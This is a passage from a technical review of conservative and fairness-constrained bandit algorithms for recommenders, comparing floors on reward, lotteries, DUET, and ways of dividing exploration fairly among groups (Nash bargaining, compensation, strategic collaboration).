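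The method fails when α = 0, because default rounds then add nothing to the budget and the learner can never try anything else. EAIR corresponds to α = 0, which is why it depends on priors.

### What counts toward the budget

Conservative UCB's guarantee applies to mean rewards, which the learner cannot observe. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead constrains the rewards the learner actually receives, and assumes that the default always gives the same reward. The learner can then calculate its budget directly from past rewards. If rewards cannot be negative, it can satisfy the constraint with certainty by trying something other than the default only when the budget covers a reward of zero.

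This also requires far fewer default rounds. Suppose the alternative gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the default always gives 0.5. With α = 0.1, a success adds 0.55 to the budget and a failure subtracts 0.45. A learner that tries the alternative whenever the budget can cover a failure needs only about 21 default rounds on average, compared with about 530 under Conservative UCB. It can use what it gains from a success immediately, without first showing that the alternative's mean is high.

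Two papers give the learner an initial allowance. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) adds a fixed reserve to the budget. In the running example, a reserve of 4.5 would allow ten worthless trials before the first default round. Data from before deployment can improve the learner's estimates but do not add to the budget, and the guarantee again concerns means. In *SHPRR* (2026), the learner seeks the best option and cannot play the default. Its total realized shortfall must stay within the allowance after every trial, and the learner can replenish the allowance only by earning more than the default's mean.

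*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies the running-total floor to recommenders that learn from users' preferences between pairs of items. In one set of experiments, the constrained learner's total never fell below 99.1% of the baseline's, and its regret was 1.39 times the unconstrained learner's. In another, the unconstrained learner began at about 86% of the baseline's total and stayed below the floor for roughly the first 190 rounds. The constrained learner never fell below 101%, but its regret was 2.69 times the unconstrained learner's. Always recommending the baseline would have led to about 2.5 times the constrained learner's regret. These totals count only the better item of each pair, so they overstate what users get if users sometimes end up with the worse one.

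### A floor for every option chosen

A stricter guarantee requires the option chosen in every round to have a mean of at least (1 − α)μ₀. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, point out that this requirement cannot be met with high probability when the options are unrelated. Playing the safe option gives no information about the others, and the first trial of any other option may break the constraint.

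A floor on each round becomes possible if trying one option gives information about similar ones. In a *linear bandit*, each option is a list of numbers, such as the doses of two drugs, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The learner does not know the weights but can learn them by making small changes to the default.

Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, turn this into an algorithm. The learner estimates the weights from past results and builds a confidence region around the estimate. An option counts as safe only if it meets the floor for every set of weights in the region. The learner then chooses among the safe options by *Thompson sampling*, drawing a plausible set of weights at random and picking the option that is best for those weights. If it finds no safe option or has too little data, it uses the default with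 a small random change.

In one of the paper's simulations, the learner can make only a small change to the default. The default is (0.6, 0.5) and the true weights are (0.5, 0.4), so the default's mean reward is 0.5. With α = 0.2, the floor is 0.4. The learner knows only that the weight vector has length at most 1. The paper's formula allows it to combine 14/15 of the default with a random step of length 1/15. The default part contributes 0.467 and the step can reduce the reward by at most 0.067, so the mean reward is at least 0.4 whatever the weights are. In the simulation, the expected reward stayed above the floor in all 3,000 rounds shown.

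With high probability, the algorithm's regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and it uses the modified default in only about log T rounds. The bound on the number of these rounds grows as 1/α⁴, so halving α multiplies it by 16. If α = 0, the permitted step has length zero and the learner cannot explore.

If the standard treatment works for 50% of patients and α is 0.2, the constraint allows the algorithm to give a patient a treatment that works for 40%. Moradipari and colleagues' claim that, in a clinical trial, the constraint ensures that experimentation "does not cause harm to any single patient's health" is therefore too strong. The method also needs a continuous range of options between the default and the alternatives, such as a range of doses, so it doesn't fit a choice between surgery and medication.

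*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) uses a separate safety limit that every chosen option must meet with high probability. Bahar and colleagues compare EAIR to this model because both impose a constraint in every round. The best option may break the safety limit, in which case the learner must find the best option that meets it. With a floor on reward alone, the best option always meets the floor, even if the learner can't yet show that it does.

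### Mixing a safe option with a risky one

The learner can explore unrelated options if the constraint applies to a lottery. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020), each option has a mean reward and a mean cost between 0 and 1. In each round the learner chooses a *policy*, which is a lottery over the options, equivalent to a portfolio, and its expected cost must not exceed a limit τ. The learner starts with one option whose cost c is below τ.

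A floor on reward fits this model if cost is defined as one minus reward. With the earlier numbers, the default costs 0.5 and the limit is 0.55. An untried option might cost 1, so the learner may include it with probability p if

0.5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p ≤ 0.55, so p ≤ 0.1

This is the same rate as in conservative bandits, nine default rounds for each trial. But here each person has a 10% chance of the trial, rather than nine people getting the default and the tenth getting the trial.

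In each round, the algorithm estimates rewards optimistically and costs pessimistically, then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. As with EAIR, it never needs to mix more than two options. The paper's simulations use four options with rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. If the limit is 0.1, the last option's cost is twice the limit, so the best policy picks it half the time and the first option otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.4.

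With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy used is within the limit. The cost estimates may still be wrong, and even if they are right, a person can draw the risky option by chance.

Regret against the best permitted policy is at most of order √(KT)/(τ − c), up to logarithmic factors. A small gap between c and τ slows learning because the safe option leaves little room to try other options. The 2024 paper by Pacchiano and colleagues replaces the factor 1/(τ − c) with (1 − r)/(τ − c), where r is the safe option's mean reward. For a gap of 0.05, this factor is 10 if r is 0.5 but 2 if r is 0.9, since a higher r leaves less to gain from finding a better option.

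Some dependence on the gap τ − c is unavoidable. The 2020 paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of max(√(KT), 1/(τ − c)²). If the gap is as small as 1/√T, regret can grow in proportion to T, as it can under EAIR.

An allowance also prevents the lock-in from the treatment example, where a single failure could end the trials of a better treatment. If the recommender may fall 10% below the standard treatment's success rate, it can give the new treatment with probability at least 0.1 however bad the first results were, so it can keep collecting data.

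The best long-run policy can be a lottery. Carlsson, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints*, describe a person who wants the tastiest meal plan that meets nutritional limits and may have to alternate between dishes. They distinguish between meeting the limits only in the final plan and meeting them throughout the search. For a recommender, only the second protects the people who take part in the search.

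### When the default already covers every option

The best recent results drop the fraction α and directly limit the total loss relative to the default. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents DUET, an algorithm whose expected total loss relative to a baseline grows only as log T. A floor with α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, by comparison, permits a total shortfall of 50,000 over a million rounds. DUET also keeps regret to about √T against an adversary and to a power of log T when rewards come from a fixed distribution with a single best choice. It does not require advance knowledge of which case applies or how many rounds there will be.

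DUET mixes a learning algorithm with the baseline, at first choosing each with probability one half, and runs two tests on the observed losses. If the learner's estimated regret exceeds a set limit, DUET doubles the limit and restarts with less weight on the learner. Otherwise, if the baseline has fallen far enough behind the best choice in hindsight, DUET doubles the learner's weight. By then the learner has an estimated lead over the baseline that offsets the losses the added weight might cause.

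According to Hu and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Müller and coauthors had already limited the loss relative to the baseline to a constant, but only for a known number of rounds and a baseline that plays each possible action some of the time. DUET requires only that the baseline sometimes use each component of the actions. In a road network, for example, the baseline's routes must together include every stretch of road, but the best route need not be one of them.

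This requirement excludes a default that always takes the same road, since following it provides no data about the others. Hu and colleagues prove that, without coverage, keeping the loss relative to the baseline logarithmic can force regret of order T/log T, which is nearly proportional to T. A city whose drivers already use all the roads has a suitable baseline, because their ordinary trips provide data on every road.

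### One principal served repeatedly, or many served once

The table compares the main guarantees. The regret column leaves out logarithmic factors, except for DUET.

| Method | What it guarantees | When the guarantee holds | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB | Total is at least (1 − α) of the default's | In every round, with probability 1 − δ | √(KT) + K/(αμ₀) |
| Stage-wise linear Thompson sampling | Each option chosen has at least (1 − α) of the default's mean | In every round, with high probability | √T |
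| Lotteries with limited expected cost | Each lottery's expected cost is at most τ | In every round, with probability 1 − δ | √(KT)/(τ − c) |
| DUET | Total loss to the baseline is of order log T | In expectation, for any fixed T | √T, or a power of log T with a fixed distribution |

A floor on the running total suits someone like the daily commuter, who benefits from her own trials. For her, a floor on realized rewards seems better than one on means, because she can check it against her own records and it requires less saving.

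Even she can end up permanently behind if the only alternative is worthless. With the same settings as before, Conservative UCB tries it 63 times in the first 630 rounds, then returns to the default for good. She loses 31.5 in total, though this becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of her running total.

If 630 different people arrive instead, 567 of them get the default and lose nothing, while 63 get a worthless option. The constraint holds throughout but does not protect those 63 people. The running total also does not protect people who arrive later. After 1,000 rounds with an option worth 0.6, the budget has grown by 150, enough to give 333 people in a row a worthless option without breaking the floor. UCB's selection rule would give no reason to do that, but the constraint would allow it.

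People who are served once therefore need a floor in every round. If the options are related closely enough for small steps to be informative, the floor can apply to each option chosen, which is the closest counterpart to EPIR under noise. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) combines this floor with learning across related tasks, so data from one task can help with another. If the options are unrelated and there is no prior, the recommender can only use a lottery. The lottery gives each person the kind of protection that EAIR does, but with an allowance for loss, and the recommender should disclose that allowance.

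It also matters whose reward the floor covers. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), a network of agents takes one joint action per round, and the floor applies to the average reward across the network. If the default gives each of two agents 0.5, an action that gives one 0.9 and the other 0.1 meets this floor, even if the same agent gets 0.1 every round.

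## When the benchmark is what each principal could learn alone

A commuter who makes the same trip every day can do better than the default on her own. When the default road saves 11 minutes, an EAIR recommender has to suggest it on every trip, but she can try the second road and then keep whichever is better. Over 250 trips she would save about 530 more minutes on average than by following the recommender, even though every recommendation meets the floor.

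For someone who returns often, a more demanding benchmark is what she could achieve with a learning algorithm of her own. The same benchmark applies to a group of similar people, such as patients of the same age, who could learn from each other's results but not from anyone else's. The guarantee becomes

R(g, shared) ≤ R(g, alone), for every principal or group g

where R is regret relative to the best option open to g. A recommender can always meet this by running a separate algorithm for each group, but then nobody gains from sharing. It might seem that pooling the data could only help, but that is not always true.

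### How more data can hurt

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a navigation service for a city with two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can use either. The service uses LinUCB, a relative of UCB1 that also favors options with little data.

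If the service serves only minority drivers, most of its data are about the bottom bridge, so it sends drivers who have a choice over the top. If it also serves the majority, it has plenty of data about the top bridge and sends those drivers over the bottom. When the top bridge is better, the minority's regret stays below a constant without the majority's data but grows on the order of √T with it. When the bottom bridge is better, the two results swap.

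No algorithm can get the better result in both cases, because the bridges differ by only 1/√T, too little to detect reliably in T rounds. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, every algorithm's expected minority regret is at least order √T. A recommender that always does about as well as the minority would alone must therefore give up most of the benefit of pooling when pooling helps.

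The harm in this example is small, however. With a million users, about 2,500 minority drivers have a choice, and the bridges differ by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the minority can lose at most about 2.5 in total. The minority's good result when it learns alone is also partly luck, because the algorithm favors the top bridge when it lacks data, and that bridge happens to be better.

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example "somewhat pathological" because the gap between the bridges shrinks as the number of users grows. They show that if the gap stays fixed, any harm from the majority eventually becomes negligible compared with log T. Because this result is asymptotic, it is less reassuring for a service's early users than for a service that will run for a very long time.

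Raghavan and colleagues also find conditions under which the harm nearly disappears. If the features of the available options vary randomly enough from one user to the next, ordinary choices provide data on everything. A greedy algorithm that updates in batches then does almost as well for the minority as any algorithm would, with or without the majority's data. Its Bayesian regret is at most of order T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. This greedy algorithm is essentially a delegate, so meeting the strictest fiduciary standard in such a setting adds very little regret.

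### Learning from someone else's trials

Pooling can also leave one side doing all the exploration. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) studies several people who choose among the same noisy options in every round. A *self-reliant* person uses only her own results, while a *free rider* also watches the others.

A self-reliant learner faces the usual regret of at least order log t after t rounds. A free rider who sees the learner's choices and rewards can keep total regret below a constant. The free rider divides time into phases, each twice as long as the last, and spends each phase on the option with the best average in the learner's data. If the learner tries every option often enough, the chance of a wrong choice falls by more than half from one phase to the next, so the free rider's expected losses add up to a finite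 total. The free rider runs any trials the learner leaves out.

She may not even need to see the rewards. If the other person uses UCB, copying that person's most frequent choice is enough. Copying can fail if the other person occasionally gives up and takes a bad option for a long stretch. Jung and colleagues construct a learner who does this rarely enough to keep expected regret of order log t. They calculate that the copier's regret grows in proportion to t, but they leave out the small probability that the learner gives up. When that probability is included, their argument gives growth of at least order log t, which still rules out constant regret for the copier.

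Free riding is harder when tastes differ. A good review of a noisy restaurant is of little use to a diner who hates noise unless she knows how the reviewer feels about it. Jung and colleagues show that a free rider who doesn't know the others' tastes, or can't see their rewards, may again face regret of order log t. If she knows both, she can keep her regret constant as long as her tastes are a weighted combination of theirs and they try every option often enough.

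Free riding doesn't violate the learning-alone guarantee. The self-reliant person does what she would have done alone, and the free rider ends up better off than he would have been alone. A recommender could therefore satisfy the guarantee while giving one group the whole benefit of sharing.

### Dividing the work between two groups

Baek and Farias show that a recommender that minimizes total regret does that. Their example has two groups, A and B, which arrive equally often. Both can use a shared road with a mean reward of 0. Group A also has its own road, with mean 0.5, and group B has one with mean 0.7. Rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, and the recommender doesn't know the means.

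A good algorithm needs about 2 log T / Δ² trials to rule out an option that is Δ worse than a group's best. The shared road is 0.5 worse than the best option for group A and 0.7 worse for group B, so alone, A needs 8 log T trials of it and B needs 4.08 log T. If the groups share results, 8 log T trials in total are enough for both. Total regret is lowest when A makes all of them, because A loses less per trial. A then does no better than it would alone, and B has almost no regret.

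UCB produces this division although nothing in the algorithm specifies it. When the shared road's upper confidence bound rises above 0.5, the algorithm sends someone from A to try the road, which lowers the bound before it can reach 0.7. Baek and Farias prove that in problems of this type, every policy that minimizes long-run total regret gives no gain to the group whose best option is worse than every other group's.

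They propose treating the division of trials as a bargain in which each group learns alone if the groups can't agree. A group's *gain* is the regret it avoids by cooperating, and the *Nash solution* is the division with the highest product of gains. John Nash showed in 1950 that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: it leaves no way to help one party without hurting another, treats identical parties alike, doesn't depend on the scale used for each party's gains, and doesn't change its choice when a rejected alternative becomes unavailable. The product is zero if any group gains nothing.

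If q is the share of trials that B makes, the gains in units of log T are

A: 4 − 0.5 × 8 × (1 − q) = 4q

B: 2.857 − 0.7 × 8 × q = 2.857 − 5.6q

The product is highest at q ≈ 0.255. The table applies the long-run formulas to a million arrivals.

| Arrangement | A's trials | B's trials | A's regret | B's regret | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group alone | 110.5 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 39.5 | 94.7 |
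| Lowest total regret | 110.5 | 0 | 55.3 | 0 | 55.3 |
| Nash solution | 82.3 | 28.2 | 41.2 | 19.7 | 60.9 |

Each group gets half of the largest gain it could get without leaving the other worse off than if that group had learned alone. Total regret is 10% higher than the minimum, and the groups' combined gain is one-seventh lower than it would be at that minimum. In Baek and Farias's simulation of the same example over 3,000 rounds, total regret was 4.7% above the minimum.

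The paper's algorithm, PF-UCB, doesn't require the means as input. It re-estimates the best division of trials among the groups as data comes in. When someone arrives, it recommends an option that needs more trials if that person's group has made less than its share of them. Otherwise, it recommends the option that appears best.

The loss of combined gain, which Baek and Farias call the *price of fairness*, varies widely. In random problems with ten options, the median was 7.3% for three groups and 1.5% for fifty. In problems built to be lopsided, it rose from 33% to 52%.

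Baek and Farias also apply the idea to warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They fit a model to data on 5,700 patients and used it to calculate long-run regret by race. Minimizing total regret gave the three racial groups gains of 23.7, 69.2 and 7.6 over learning alone. The Nash solution gave them 25.6, 49.4 and 24.6, and lowered the combined gain by only 0.8%. These gains were calculated from the model and were not measured in patients. When options share features, as they do here, Baek and Farias cannot rule out that minimizing total regret leaves some group worse off than if it had learned alone.

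### Paying the people who explore

A recommender can also compensate people who explore more than they would have alone. *Learning with Limited Shared Information in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2025) studies shoppers who will share their experience of some products but not others. Its algorithm, Balanced-ETC, has each shopper try the least-tested product whose results she is willing to share, unless that product has too many trials compared with the others. As more shoppers join, average regret approaches a constant that doesn't grow with T.

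Some people still do worse than alone. If only one shopper will share results for a certain product, she has to test it for everybody. Shao and colleagues therefore require

regret − compensation + charges ≤ regret from using UCB alone

for each person. The platform cannot see how much a trial really cost her, but it can estimate this from how many trials it took to rule the option out. After s shared trials, the option's shortfall lies between about 0.19 and 5.66 times √(log T / s), at the setting used in the paper's simulations. The platform pays for each trial at the upper figure and charges every participant about 0.0016 times the same root for each shared result.

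This wide margin protects participants but is expensive for the platform. Payments for a shared trial exceed the charges it brings in unless there are at least about 3,570 participants. In the simulations, where the platform also compensates people for some unshared trials, it breaks even at about 4,000 participants. With fewer, somebody has to subsidize the scheme.

In simulations with ten options and a million rounds, everyone did better than they would have alone, once payments were included. The theorem would require about six million rounds for the same options, so the scheme seems to work sooner than the proof guarantees. The scheme assumes that people report truthfully and that money can make up for a bad outcome. The assumption about money is reasonable for a disappointing purchase, but much less so for a patient who received the wrong dose.

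### Protecting the worst-off group, or letting people leave

Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, minimize the regret of whichever group does worst. Their algorithm, Col-UCB, spreads trials across groups while limiting each group's estimated loss per round. If G groups share all K options, the worst group's regret after T rounds is of order √(KT/G), compared with √(KT) for a group learning alone. If the groups have no options in common, collaboration doesn't help. If they share only some options, the worst group's regret may improve little unless many groups share each option, because some of the groups that could try an option for the others would lose a lot by doing so.

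Protecting the worst-off group does not necessarily protect every group. Learning alone, a group with two options has worst-case regret of order √(2T), and one with a hundred options has worst-case regret of order √(100T). An algorithm that minimizes only the larger of the two regrets could let the first group's regret rise about sevenfold without affecting its objective.

In *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026) instead let people leave whenever they expect to do better alone. There are no payments, and the only incentive to explore is access to other people's results. In each round of their scheme, CAOS, participants first reveal which option they took. Only those who followed the plan then tell each other what rewards they received, so nobody can skip a trial and still collect that round's data. Following the scheme is a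 Nash equilibrium (nobody gains by deviating while the others comply), provided participants can verify each other's choices and rewards.

If the plan gives everyone the same option in each round, each person does at least as well as under full cooperation. Plans that treat people unequally can collapse. Suppose learning alone has regret R, and a plan for ten people picks one at random to bear regret 2R while the other nine bear 2R/9 each. Before the draw, everyone expects regret 0.4R and would join. But the person picked would rather learn alone, so she leaves. The plan then picks another person, who also leaves, and so on until nobody is left. The 60/40 lottery on the roads fails the same way when drivers can refuse.

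### Where learning alone is the weaker benchmark

To do as well as the principal would by learning alone, a recommender has to find better options about as quickly as she would, not just avoid doing worse than the default. This standard is harder to check because nobody observes what she would have learned. It also depends on which algorithm we assume she uses. Shao and colleagues choose UCB, and a better algorithm would raise the standard.

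But a principal learning alone makes mistakes, and this benchmark allows the recommender to make as many. In the two-group example, the best road for A is its own. If that road is also A's default, a recommender that always suggests it has no regret, while this benchmark allows a regret of 55.3.

A group can also gain overall while some of its members lose. Under the Nash solution, members of A make about 82 trips on the worse road and members of B make about 28. A person who travels only once could do no better alone than take the default, and the group's gain does not compensate that person for taking the worse road.

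The two guarantees conflict for the commuter whose default saves 11 minutes. She can do as well as she would alone only if somebody tries the second road, but that road's expected saving is 10 minutes, which is less than her default's. A 10% allowance would permit the trial by lowering the minimum expected saving to 9.9 minutes.
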